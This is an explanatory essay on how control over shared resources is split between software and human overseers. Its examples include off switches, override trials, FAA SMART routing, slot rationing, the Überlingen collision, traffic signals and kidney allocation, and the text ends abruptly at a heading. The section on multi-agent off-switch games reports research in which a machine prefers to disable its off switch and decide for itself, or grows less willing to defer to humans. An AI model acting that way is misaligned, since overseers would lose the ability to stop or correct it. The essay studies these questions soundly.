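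But a person can sometimes redirect a resource just by stopping the system. Suppose that whenever somebody stops the software, the scanner goes back to yesterday's paper list, which gave emergency three hours, cancer three and orthopaedics four. Under the board's present rule, orthopaedics gets none. The head of orthopaedics would gain four hours by pressing the stop button. Those hours would be worth 12 to her patients, but the total benefit would fall from 72 to 57.

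Leaving the scanner idle would remove that gain, but it would also make threats easier. Orthopaedics would lose nothing while the other two departments together would lose 72, so the head of orthopaedics could demand an hour in return for not pressing the button. Departments should therefore report ordinary faults to the booking desk, which has no claim on the hours, and the desk should decide whether to stop the system. Anyone in the room should still be able to halt the scanner itself if it is about to injure a patient.

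Urgent redirections are harder because the patient may not be able to wait for a second signature. The desk could let one doctor take the hour and have somebody review her decision the same day, but by then another patient would have lost the hour. Transplant teams face a harsher version of this problem when they pass over the next person on the list.

### What the system should fall back on

Critch and Krueger argue that shutting down should usually mean a *handoff*, in which the system passes control safely to people or to another system. If a self-driving car on a motorway responded to a shutdown order by no longer steering, it would probably crash. They propose defining a safe shutdown as reaching a state from which a human controller can proceed safely.

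For a shared resource, the fallback also has to keep dividing whatever people still need. The hospital might use equal hours for the rest of the day, because the desk can work them out by hand without data from the broken software. But emergency would get only 3.33 hours, so the desk would have to keep some time free for urgent patients. A pumping station might hold its last safe pressure, which would work for an hour or two but not if demand changed.

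The people who take over need practice and enough time to understand the situation. Critch and Krueger point out that a method for handing a car back to its driver may not work for air traffic control, where several controllers would have to coordinate as they took over. They also describe Electric Elves, an early program that arranged meetings and meals for a group of researchers at the University of Southern California for six months. Before handing a decision to a person, the program considered how well that person was likely to decide, how likely they were to answer in time, and how much harm a delay would do.

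Stopping many systems together can be dangerous even if each can stop safely alone. One doctor can take a day off sick, but a hospital cannot manage if all its doctors are off at once. Stopping only some of the systems can be just as bad. If a hospital shuts off its scanner software, for example, it might also need to pause the program that sends porters to collect patients, or the porters would bring patients to a closed room.

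A time limit shortens wrong stops without making it harder to stop the system. Suppose a wrong stop occurs on 18% of days and lasts five hours on average if nobody corrects it. The hospital would lose an average of 54 minutes of automatic scheduling a day. If one person's stop expired after 30 minutes unless a second person renewed it, the loss would fall to about 5.4 minutes. The board would also have to decide what happens if nobody answers the request to renew. Restarting the software is reasonable after a suspected double booking, but not after a fault that could injure someone.

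### Several machines, and several people giving orders

Most models of the off switch have one machine and one human. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) adds a second machine. Each machine can take either of two actions or ask the human to choose for it. The paper calls the system corrigible when the only *Nash equilibrium* is for both machines to ask. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which neither machine could do better by changing its own choice alone.

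When each machine's best action doesn't depend on what the other does, the machines are more likely to ask the human if the human chooses correctly more often, as most people would expect. One example is two industrial robots that don't know which of two materials to process.

The result changes when the machines suspect that they may interfere with each other, so that each one's best action depends on the other's, as in rock-paper-scissors. For some combinations of beliefs, a machine becomes less willing to ask the human as the human becomes more reliable. The researchers found this by computing the outcomes and say it is hard to predict by intuition. They also found combinations where both machines still ask. A hospital with one program for scanner hours and another for staff could not assume that better-trained operators would make both programs more willing to defer.

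They also studied a program that defends a computer network against an attacker and may ask a human what to do. Let *p* be the probability that the human picks the better of two moves. As in the game with one machine, a program with some doubt always has a reason to ask if *p* is 1, and never gains by asking if *p* is 1/2. The program never asks if *p* is 0 because the human wants the opposite result. When a right choice always beats a wrong one by the same amount, their condition means that the program should ask only if the human is right more often than its own best guess. For example, a program that is 80% sure of its move should ask only a human who is right more than 80% of the time.

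This model still has only one human overseer. In a hospital, *p* depends on both the person and the question. For the head of orthopaedics, *p* may be close to 1 when the question is which of her own patients needs a scan, and close to 0 when it is whether the cancer department should get an hour of scanner time that she wants.

Letting each department veto the software's plans would make things worse. If the default were equal hours, every change to a full timetable would take time from some department, which would then veto it. If two department heads had to agree to stop a change, the heads of emergency and cancer could let through a plan that left orthopaedics with no hours.

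In other models, a machine's doubt about what people want may not be enough to keep its off switch working. *The Veto Variable* reports that the original researchers recognized that a machine with another source of the same information might prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Scheduling software that can read every patient's records has such a source. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead gives the machine a small set of built-in values. In a version of the game where each side has private information, these values guarantee that the machine will accept being stopped. *The Oversight Game* (2025) explains that this approach ranks the machine's goals in a strict order and does not depend on the machine being unsure what people want.

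Such a machine would protect the switch whether or not the person pressing it was right. That helps when the machine is badly mistaken, but it also removes a check on bad orders, so the hospital would have to be more careful about who had access to the switch. *The Oversight Game* itself deals with when to use limited human attention.

### Do people's overrides improve results?

Some of the best evidence comes from a car parts retailer that used software to pick out slow-selling products to remove from its shelves. Its buyers rejected more than half of those choices. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a 12-month trial that Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran at the retailer on more than 30,000 products. The company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others that the researchers chose at random.

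*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* reports that the buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. But for products new to the market, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. The software had no sales history for these products, while the buyers could ask suppliers what was selling. Most of the stock was older, so the losses on it outweighed the gains on new products.

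*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomised trials at Zalando, an online fashion company where three of the four researchers worked. Software sets the prices, and category managers can replace them with lower ones. The researchers rated each proposed override by comparing the profit margins they expected from the manager's price and the software's.

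| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides blocked | The worst-rated half | All |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Countries | 12 | 8 |
| Effect on prices | +30% | +14% |
| Effect on revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Effect on profit | +237% | No significant change |

The figures for the second trial cover products whose prices managers tried to change. The 237% looks less dramatic given how small the profits were, since one half of the products in the first trial would have lost money on average if the overrides had gone ahead. In the second trial, blocking the better-rated overrides reduced profits. The managers knew about fashion trends that the software missed, but they had to set the same discount in every country, even where demand differed. The company would do better to block only the overrides it can predict will fail than to accept or reject them all.

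Managers also override software about when to act. In a field experiment on automatic restocking, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) found that store managers often delayed orders the system recommended and rushed to order when it had recommended nothing. In hiring, Carrier Management (2015) reports that when recruiters passed over the software's highest-rated applicants for lower-rated ones, then hired the highest-rated later, those later hires stayed about 8% longer than the lower-rated ones. The comparison was not randomised, and staying in a job is only one measure of a good hire.

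Evidence from courts suggests that some people are better than others at overriding an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who decide whether to release people before trial in a US city. The data run from October 2016 onwards, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it, and most did no better than chance. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

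*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, suggests that the best judges may be better at picking out what matters from information the algorithm lacks. That evidence comes from only 62 judges. In one trial the review describes, judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. In a sentencing study it also describes, the defendant's race, age, job and marital status predicted when judges would depart from the algorithm's advice. Black defendants received longer sentences, which suggests that some overrides came from bias.

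These studies suggest that the right to override should depend on the person and the kind of case. For example, a buyer whose overrides work well for new products may do badly with old ones. The studies don't show how well people would override a system that divides a resource. A retailer can judge an override by its profit, but a hospital has to weigh one department's patients against another's.

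People can also fail to intervene when they should. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations, the ones a monitor is usually there to catch. Better software may make it harder to stay alert. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters who worked with lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance, mostly because of gains among the more experienced recruiters. Hospitals could give staff regular practice with faults to help them stay alert when the software is good.

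### Limiting and recording overrides

A rule-maker could give each operator a fixed number of overrides. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out when to use them. Suppose a caseworker has two cases left and one override. In half of all cases an override gains nothing, and in the rest it is equally likely to gain 2 or 14. An override saved for the last case therefore gains ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 14 = 4 on average. She should use it now if it would gain 14, but save it if it would gain only 2.

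Multiplying every gain from overriding by 10 would not change how often the person overrides the system, because saving an override for later would also be worth 10 times as much. Her choice depends on how the gains are spread across cases. If a few cases bring far larger gains than the rest, she should wait for one, but if most gains are similar, she should use her overrides early.

Pokharel and colleagues compared this model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers choose between emergency shelter and scarcer transitional housing. Caseworkers made more overrides toward a type of housing when departures had recently freed places there. Override rates also peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. The researchers caution that staffing and intake schedules could explain the timing, and override rates alone don't show whether the families did better.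 Still, the pattern suggests a problem with budgets, because a family's chance of an exception may depend partly on the day it arrives.

Another safeguard is to make operators write down their reasons. The board could then see which reasons come up often enough to justify changing the rule, and compare each person's overrides with what happened to the patients. If a clerk makes one override a week and is right 60% of the time, the board would need about two years of records to be reasonably confident that she was doing better than a coin toss. It would also need to be able to tell which overrides were right.

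Rules about human oversight often assume that it works. Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are often unable to do the oversight the policies expect. The policies also make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms, and for agencies and vendors to avoid blame for the harm. He thinks written reasons and a supervisor's approval still need testing as safeguards. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the case before the agency could adopt the system.

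The hospital could gather that evidence for the scanner by running a trial like the car-parts retailer's, following some overrides and ignoring others at random. But it could hardly ignore a doctor who said a patient was losing the use of his legs. It could limit the trial to requests where the two patients have nearly equal claims, but it would then learn nothing about urgent cases, where overrides matter most.

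## How do air and road traffic systems divide authority?

Aircraft and cars belonging to many owners compete for the same space, so air traffic agencies and city road departments have long had to decide who sets the rules, who can make exceptions and who can stop traffic. Neither field gives one person all of these powers. A regional air traffic manager can reject a computer's advice about routes, and an airline can rearrange its own landing times. But in the last seconds before a collision, pilots must obey a machine even if a controller tells them otherwise. On the road, by contrast, drivers must obey a police officer even if the traffic light conflicts with the officer's instructions.

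### Route advice from SMART

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, launched a planning system called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) over Washington on 21 September 2026. SMART predicts where flights will exceed what the airspace or an airport can handle, and suggests new routes or departure times, ideally before takeoff. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the company Air Space Intelligence developed SMART under a 12-year, $875 million contract.

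The system combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. At least part of it learns from data. According to CAPA's *US FAA Administrator*, agency head Bryan Bedford said that three companies had used machine learning to build simulated copies of the airspace, all of which represented how it really works "at about a 96% confidence level." This figure doesn't measure the quality of SMART's advice, because a simulation can match real traffic closely and still recommend a poor route.

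SMART could help planners manage traffic around storms. The FAA usually closes "large, rectangular boxes" of airspace around bad weather, but storms are irregular and often have gaps that planes could fly through safely. According to a government fact sheet cited in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026), SMART forecasts a storm's effect on traffic so that planners can use those gaps.

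When a gap has room for only one more plane, somebody has to choose which one goes. Suppose a jet with 50 passengers would save 20 minutes and a jet with 180 passengers would save 8. The smaller jet should go if the planner counts minutes of flying, but the larger one should go if she counts minutes of passengers' time, because it would save 1,440 of them rather than 1,000. In an earlier fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the FAA wrote that the system would help the agency and the airlines agree on the "most efficient routes and departure times," but it did not define efficiency.

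### Who can decline the advice

According to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026), specialists at the SMART center in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the FAA's command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center passes them to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act on them. Controllers still have to keep the aircraft apart. Phillip Buckendorf, the chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, has described the human operator as "the decider."

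There are good reasons to let local managers decline. The specialists in Washington can see traffic across the country, but a local manager may know that one of her controllers is new or that a radio has been unreliable all morning.

Still, knowing that a human decides isn't enough. A local manager might accept a new route that a controller with 15 planes already on his screen thinks he cannot handle. In October, members of Congress asked the FAA whether a controller could refuse in that situation, how the agency would record a refusal, and how much weight staff should give to the recommendations. Having several people in the chain is less reassuring if each assumes that someone earlier has checked the advice.

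Airline dispatchers have used similar advice for longer. Michigan Public's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) describes how dispatchers at Alaska Airlines, who were skeptical at first, work with routing suggestions from the same company. Alaska's Bret Peyton calls them a "decision-making aid." Under US rules, an airline's dispatcher and the pilot share responsibility for planning and releasing a flight. A dispatcher who rejects a suggestion is therefore using authority she already has, and if she is wrong, her own airline pays for the extra fuel.

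That is close to the off-switch game, with one organisation on the human side. The FAA's local managers, by contrast, decide for every airline that uses their airspace. If they wrongly decline a route, the airline and its passengers suffer, and accepting one may slow somebody else's flight. Skeptics also doubt that a tool that works for one airline will work for the whole country.

### What the early figures cover

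On 10 November the FAA extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 of its en route centers, which handle planes between airports. The agency credited SMART with helping to find new routes for 180 flights in the 50 days since its launch, or fewer than four a day. The new routes saved an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight, and the time saved totaled about 30 hours. One flight, from Tampa to Dallas, saved 42 minutes.

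These figures count only the flights that changed route, so they don't show how often managers accepted SMART's suggestions. The acceptance rate would be 90% if SMART made 200 suggestions, but 10% if it made 1,800. Even that rate wouldn't show whether the advice was good unless the FAA also checked how flights fared when managers declined it.

The savings also leave out effects on other flights. If each rerouted plane saved 10 minutes but joined a busy route and delayed three others by two minutes each, the net saving would be four minutes. Experienced planners might also have found some of the 180 routes without SMART. SMART can't yet be compared with similar tools abroad. Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, told the Associated Press that no other country has a working tool like it, although Europe's air traffic authority is testing one.

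The FAA also expanded the system sooner than it had planned, after 50 days. Before the launch, Bedford had said that a 90-day test would come before any wider use, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report.

*House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House Democrats had already written a letter asking for a pause. They had heard that frontline workers learned of the launch only days in advance or not at all. Most Democrats on the House transportation committee then asked Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, to investigate. They feared that SMART could interfere with experienced controllers' decisions or invent safety-critical information.

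Twenty-four House Democrats wrote to the FAA again on 24 November. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they had still seen no substantive evidence that the agency had properly validated the system before expanding it. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of the expansion. If those reports are true, the people best placed to notice bad advice had a reason to keep quiet about it.

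The main reply to these critics is that SMART doesn't control aircraft. In Ogozalek and Pawlyk's *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (2026), a participant in the project says that it does not focus on "safety critical functions." A bad suggestion should therefore cause delays rather than deaths, because a controller still decides whether to use it. This reply is persuasive as long as the controller has time to think, but it is weaker on a stormy evening in an understaffed center, when a new route adds to the work of the controller who is supposed to catch its faults.

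Three days after the expansion, the FAA grounded flights nationwide for about five hours. Sources told CBS News that an update to the air traffic network had caused a system crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). The FAA ruled out SMART as a cause, noting that it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

That separation should also make SMART fairly easy to switch off, since controllers can work without it. This may change, because in *MODERN SKIES* (2026) the FAA describes SMART as part of a larger system from the same company, which will become the "technological backbone" of the command center. Managers there will use the larger system to adjust schedules and routes, so a fault in it could take away the tools they would fall back on without SMART. The November letter includes a question about what safeguards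 the FAA has for an outage.

### What airlines can refuse

Airlines had their own worries about SMART, although their trade association had welcomed the project in June. Raw Story reports that after about three months of almost weekly meetings, the airlines still did not know whether they could opt out. They feared the FAA might relieve bottlenecks by using the tool to cancel and reschedule flights. Their worries eased somewhat when officials told them its first use would be limited.

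Bedford said in October that SMART would not "nationalise" airline schedules but would "provide recommendations to the airlines on their own schedules," according to CAPA's *FAA Administrator*. He has called today's scheduling "a free for all" that controllers have to sort out.

These two statements are hard to reconcile. Suppose five airlines each schedule a departure for eight o'clock, when the runway can take only four. SMART recommends that one of them leave at 8:10. If that airline agrees, the other four leave on time, and if it refuses, all five risk a delay. Each airline would prefer that another take the later slot. Voluntary advice might therefore not clear the bottleneck, but if the FAA made the advice binding, the FAA would be setting schedules.

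Neither the June announcement nor the earlier fact sheet explains how an airline can contest a recommendation or what happens if it declines one. An airline could raise the matter with the command center, which already consults airlines during the day about weather and delays. But to show that SMART favored its competitors, the airline would need to know what SMART had recommended to them.

### Sharing landing slots in bad weather

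The FAA has a much older method that divides landing times by a fixed rule. When fog or storms reduce the number of planes an airport can land, the agency can hold flights at their departure airports and give each one a later arrival time, called a *slot*. Waiting at a gate is safer and cheaper than circling in the air. Planes already in the air are exempt, and the FAA often exempts long flights too.

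The basic rule, *ration-by-schedule*, assigns slots in the order of the arrival times that airlines originally published. Suppose an airport normally lands a plane every 5 minutes, but fog cuts this to one every 10. Three airlines, A, B and C, have six flights due.

| Flight | Scheduled arrival | First slot | Slot after A cancels A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 8:00 | 8:00 | 8:00 |
| B1 | 8:05 | 8:10 | 8:10 |
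| A2 | 8:10 | 8:20 | Cancelled |
| C1 | 8:15 | 8:30 | 8:30 |
| A3 | 8:20 | 8:40 | 8:20 |
| B2 | 8:25 | 8:50 | 8:40 |

When airline A cancels A2, it keeps the 8:20 slot and can move A3 into it, so that A3 lands on time instead of 20 minutes late. The move leaves the 8:40 slot empty, and a procedure called *compression* fills it by moving B2 up from 8:50. The total delay for the five remaining flights falls from 65 minutes to 35.

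Compression also helps if airline A can't use the empty slot itself. If A3 is late and cannot land before 8:30, the program gives the 8:20 slot to C1, which is ready. Airline A gets C1's old 8:30 slot for A3, and B2 moves into A3's old slot at 8:40. Three flights land 10 minutes earlier, and none lands later.

An airline's right to swap its own flights solves part of the problem of comparing benefits. Airline A may prefer to save A3 because it carries many connecting passengers, or because its crew will soon reach their legal limit on working hours. The airline doesn't have to explain this to the FAA or put a number on the benefit. It compares only its own flights, where it knows the most and bears most of the cost.

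The rule does nothing similar between airlines. Even if C1 has the most urgent passengers of all, it still lands at 8:30 in the table, because airline C has no second flight to swap with it. Large airlines gain much more from swapping than small ones. An airline that schedules more flights at a busy hour also gets more slots when fog comes, so ration-by-schedule is not completely strategy-proof, although running extra flights just to hold a place in the queue would be expensive.

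### Why airlines used to hide cancellations

Until the late 1990s, the FAA's software ordered flights by their latest expected arrival times and gave no slot to a cancelled flight. This penalized airlines for telling the FAA about cancellations, even though it seems sensible not to give a slot to a flight that doesn't need to land.

With the same six flights, if airline A reported that it had cancelled A2, the other flights moved up in order. C1 got the 8:20 slot, A3 got 8:30 and B2 got 8:40, so A3 was 10 minutes late. If airline A didn't report the cancellation, the software still reserved the 8:20 slot for A2. The airline could then put A3 in that slot and land it on time, but nobody used the 8:40 slot, and B2 landed at 8:50.

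Airline A lost 10 minutes by being honest, but if it had stayed silent, airline B would have lost the same amount of time. Controllers also had inaccurate information about the evening's traffic, and the airport wasted landing times on days when it had too few.

The old method also punished airlines for reporting delays. Suppose A2 needed a repair and could not land before 8:30. If the airline reported this, the software put A2 at the back of the queue, behind B2, with a slot at 8:50, and A3 landed at 8:30. If the airline kept quiet, it held the slots at 8:20 and 8:40. It could then land A3 at 8:20 and A2 at 8:40, each 10 minutes earlier than if it had reported the delay.

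The FAA and the airlines worked out the new rules together and began using them in 1998. Because ration-by-schedule assigns slots from the original timetable, an airline keeps its slots when it reports a problem. Under compression, an airline that gives up a slot it cannot use may get a usable one in return. This probably keeps airlines more honest than fines would, and the FAA doesn't have to investigate whether a plane is broken.

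SMART could bring back the old problem. The FAA wants to find conflicts "days, weeks, and even months in advance," so airlines may change their timetables on its advice long before anyone can forecast fog. Suppose airline A agrees to move flight A2 from 8:10 to 8:30. If fog comes and the FAA uses the new timetable, A2 goes to the back of the queue and lands at 8:50. If the airline had refused, A2 would have landed at 8:20. Airlines would soon learn to refuse such changes. The FAA could avoid this by letting a flight keep its original place in the queue when its airline accepts SMART's advice.

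### Conflicting commands at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both crews had received instructions in time to avoid the collision, but they followed instructions from different sources.

Each plane carried a *traffic collision avoidance system*, or TCAS, which follows fixed rules. When two planes get dangerously close, their TCAS units coordinate by radio so that one crew hears a command to climb and the other a command to descend. TCAS did not show these commands to controllers on the ground.

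A controller in Zurich was responsible for both planes. He noticed late that they were flying toward each other at about 36,000 feet, and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction, and the DHL crew followed TCAS.

| | DHL plane stays level | DHL plane descends |
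|---|---|---|
| Russian plane descends | They pass safely (both crews follow the controller) | They collide |
| Russian plane climbs | They pass safely | They pass safely (both crews follow TCAS) |

The controller had given the DHL crew no instruction, so under his plan they would have stayed level. Either his plan or the one from TCAS would have worked if both crews had followed it. The planes collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

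The controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance had shut down the main telephone lines and weakened the system that should have warned him of conflicts. Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw the danger but couldn't reach him by phone. His employer, Skyguide, had tolerated leaving one person on duty at night. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide.

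German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Russian crew's manual treated air traffic control as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as an addition to it, so their choice to follow the controller was understandable. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets had narrowly missed each other in a similar conflict, when one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. About 100 people were hurt.

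In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body that sets standards for flying, clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS command even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the plane. They must never maneuver in the direction opposite to the command. Once a crew reports a TCAS command, the controller must not try to change the plane's path until the crew reports that the danger is over.

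So on one question, for perhaps half a minute, a machine's commands take priority over those of the person who otherwise directs the traffic. This is because TCAS can give both crews matching commands within seconds, whereas the controller has to speak to them one after the other on a busy radio. TCAS isn't generally better at directing traffic, since the controller can see planes that are further away and may know about a storm or a military exercise below. It also matters a great deal that every crew knows in advance which command to follow. A rule that always put the controller first could have prevented this collision too, but it would have failed whenever a controller overlooked a conflict.

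The rule still depends on both crews following it, so engineers also changed the software. TCAS can reverse its commands if one plane moves the wrong way, but the version on these planes did not reverse them when the planes were at almost the same height. A later version corrects this.

### Fire engines and buses at a junction

Most drivers at a junction don't ask anyone for a green light. The city's engineers decide how long each street gets a green light, and the signal carries out their plan. But some vehicles can ask for an exception, and engineers distinguish two kinds.

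*Preemption* interrupts a traffic signal's normal plan. A fire engine sends a code by light or radio, and the junction gives it a green as soon as it safely can. Trains also use preemption where a railway crosses a road near a junction, and they normally come first because they can't stop in time. *Priority* only adjusts the plan. When a bus approaches, the traffic signal may hold its green for a few more seconds or start its next green early, but the other streets still get their turn.

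National US standards also allow preemption, but not bus priority, to shorten the time pedestrians have to cross. Neither may shorten the yellow light. The different treatment of pedestrians makes sense because a few seconds can decide whether a fire crew saves someone, while a late bus is mostly a nuisance. But a slow walker who is already in the road when a fire engine approaches has to rely on its driver to see her, and nobody consulted her about this arrangement.

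Whether a bus should get priority depends on what the city counts. For example, at a junction where the main street has a green light for 50 seconds out of every 90, a bus that arrives six seconds after the green ends would have to wait 34 seconds for the next one. Holding the green for six more seconds would let the bus through, but eight cars on the side street would each wait six seconds longer.

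| What the city counts | Saved on the main street | Lost on the side street |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 1 × 34 = 34 seconds | 8 × 6 = 48 seconds |
| People (40 on the bus, 12 in the cars) | 40 × 34 = 1,360 seconds | 12 × 6 = 72 seconds |

The signal should hold the bus if it counts vehicles, but should clearly let it through if it counts people. Sensor data can't determine which of the two the signal should count. Many cities compromise by giving priority only to buses that are running late. That spares drivers on side streets unnecessary waiting, but gives a bus company a reason to publish a timetable that its drivers can't keep.

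Preemption is even more tempting to abuse. Private drivers used to be able to buy devices that imitated a fire engine's signal, and in 2005 Congress made it a crime for unauthorized people to use or sell them. Newer equipment checks a code that identifies the vehicle. This keeps out unauthorized vehicles, but it doesn't stop an ambulance crew from using preemption when there is no emergency. The city would have to compare its signal records with the emergency calls to detect that.

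When two fire engines approach a junction from different streets, the signal usually serves whichever request arrives first, leaving the second crew with a red light. Emergency drivers therefore still have to slow down and look, even when they have requested a green. Afterward, the signal can take several minutes to get back in sync with those at neighboring junctions, so drivers who never saw the fire engine may also wait longer.

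### How a side street can wait forever

Many traffic signals repeat a fixed plan for each time of day. *Adaptive* signals use cameras, radar or sensors in the road to adjust their timing to the traffic. Two of the most widely used adaptive systems, SCATS from Sydney and SCOOT from Britain, date from the 1970s and 1980s and follow formulas that people wrote.

The simplest way to weigh the streets is to serve the longest queue. A better method also checks whether the cars will have anywhere to go. Researchers call it *max pressure*. It calculates the pressure of each possible green light as

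pressure = *s* × (*q* − *d*)

Here *q* is the number of cars waiting, *d* is the number already in the road ahead, and *s* is how many cars per second can pass on green. The signal gives green to the street with the highest pressure. If a main street has 12 cars waiting and 9 already in the road ahead, the difference is 3. A side street with 5 cars waiting and an empty road ahead has a difference of 5. If cars pass equally fast on both, the side street goes first even though its queue is shorter, because the main street's cars would soon have to stop again.

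Both methods can leave drivers on a quiet street waiting indefinitely. Suppose two cars are waiting on a side street and no others join them, while the main street always has at least five cars because new ones arrive as fast as others leave. The side street's queue never becomes the longest, so its drivers never get a green light. The greatest-total rule leaves the hospital's orthopaedic department in the same position, except that here the drivers can see who is getting the time they want.

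One remedy is to give more weight to cars that have waited longer. If a car counts for 1 when it arrives and gains another 1 for every 20 seconds it waits, the two cars count for 5 after 30 seconds, and just after that they outweigh the five cars on the main street. Engineers more often set a hard limit on how long the main street can keep its green once somebody is waiting on the side street. A limit is easier to explain to an angry resident, and it still works if somebody chose the weights badly.

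A very short limit would waste time, since nobody can use the junction for several seconds whenever the lights change. If each change takes 5 seconds and each cycle has two changes, a 60-second cycle loses a sixth of its time and a 120-second cycle loses a twelfth. The side street's guarantee delays drivers on the main street, though usually not by much.

Sensors can also miss people. If the sensor under a side street fails, an adaptive signal may treat the street as empty, so engineers often program it to give the street a green light at regular intervals once they or the software find a fault. Sensors that detect metal sometimes miss bicycles and motorcycles. Several US states let motorcyclists go carefully through a red light after a long wait, in effect letting one road user override a signal that has failed to detect her.

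### Who decides when software sets the lights

Newer systems differ considerably in how much they leave city engineers to decide. Google's Green Light is closer to SMART. It uses driving data from Google Maps to model traffic through a junction and recommends timing changes. City engineers decide whether to adopt them. In 2023, when the project covered 70 junctions in 12 cities, Google reported that early results suggested up to 30% fewer stops. Boston later reported that stop-and-go traffic had fallen by more than half at two junctions.

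Surtrac, a system from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, sets traffic lights itself. The software at each junction schedules the cars it detects and sends its forecast to neighboring junctions, second by second. It plans from current traffic and does not need to learn from past data. In a 2012 trial at nine junctions in Pittsburgh, it cut travel times by about 25% and waiting by about 40%. No engineer could approve each change fast enough, so people have to exercise their authority beforehand by setting the software's limits.

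The figures for both systems are encouraging but hard to compare. Google's 30% was its estimate of the maximum gain for a city, not an average, and a city is likely to announce its best junctions first. Surtrac's gain depends on how poor the old timing was. Measures of vehicle travel also leave out pedestrians, so a signal could reduce stops for cars by making people on foot wait longer to cross, and the published savings would not show it. A city can guard against this by measuring everyone's waiting time before it turns the system on.

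People can still take over when the software fails or something unusual happens. Staff in a traffic control room can change a junction's signal plan remotely, for example after a football match. Many signal cabinets also have a panel that police officers can use to change the lights by hand, and technicians can switch the junction to flashing lights.

Traffic signals can also stop themselves. In the United States, a separate device in the signal cabinet checks whether the lights are showing green to conflicting streets. If they are, it overrides the main controller and usually makes the lights flash red in every direction. Drivers then take turns, as they would at an all-way stop. The device can act without anyone's approval because a wrong stop here does far less harm than a missed fault, and traffic from every street can still get through, though slowly.

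A police officer directing traffic overrides all of this equipment. Every driver can see her, so they all take instructions from the same person, unlike the two crews over Überlingen. She can also see a crash or a blocked lane that the sensors have missed. But she sees only one junction, so if she waves through a long queue, she may fill the road ahead, where the next lights are still running on their own plan.

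## What happens when people override a medical ranking?

When someone overrides the ranking of patients for a donated kidney, the patients who are skipped rarely find out. Such overrides used to be rare in the United States, but by 2024 they accounted for more than a fifth of kidney transplants from deceased donors.

### The match run

More than 100,000 Americans were waiting for an organ in May 2025, and an average of 13 die waiting each day, according to *Organ Transplantation* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. When a donor becomes available, a computer system finds the patients who could medically take each organ and ranks them in a list called the *match run*, using the rules of OPTN, the national transplant network. The system applies fixed rules and does not learn from past cases whom to favor. For kidneys, a patient's rank depends mostly on how long she has waited. Children,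 patients who live nearby and patients whose immune systems would reject most kidneys get extra priority.

Patients are the claimants here, and the network's board is the rule-maker. The operators are 55 nonprofit *organ procurement organisations*, each serving one part of the country. They recover organs and offer them to hospitals' transplant programs in the order of the match run. The first program generally has an hour to accept or refuse on its patient's behalf, and the next has 30 minutes.

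Programs may refuse a kidney, for example because it is the wrong size for a patient. GAO notes that patients generally don't hear about offers their program declined for them. The right to refuse can also let a program choose among its own patients, a practice called *list diving*. In *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions*, Gupta, Huang and Martin (2026) searched 27,793 transplants from 2015 to 2018. They looked for cases where a program accepted a kidney for one patient and, at the same time or later, turned it down for at least four of its higher-ranked patients in a single batch.

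Recipients chosen this way had waited 2.20 years on average, compared with 2.64 for other recipients. Patients whom a program had passed over waited longer for their first offer, 1.64 years instead of 1.37. The choices did not significantly improve recipients' survival overall. The researchers had to infer from time stamps that the surgeons were using their discretion, because the records don't contain every medical reason for a refusal.

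### Skipping the list

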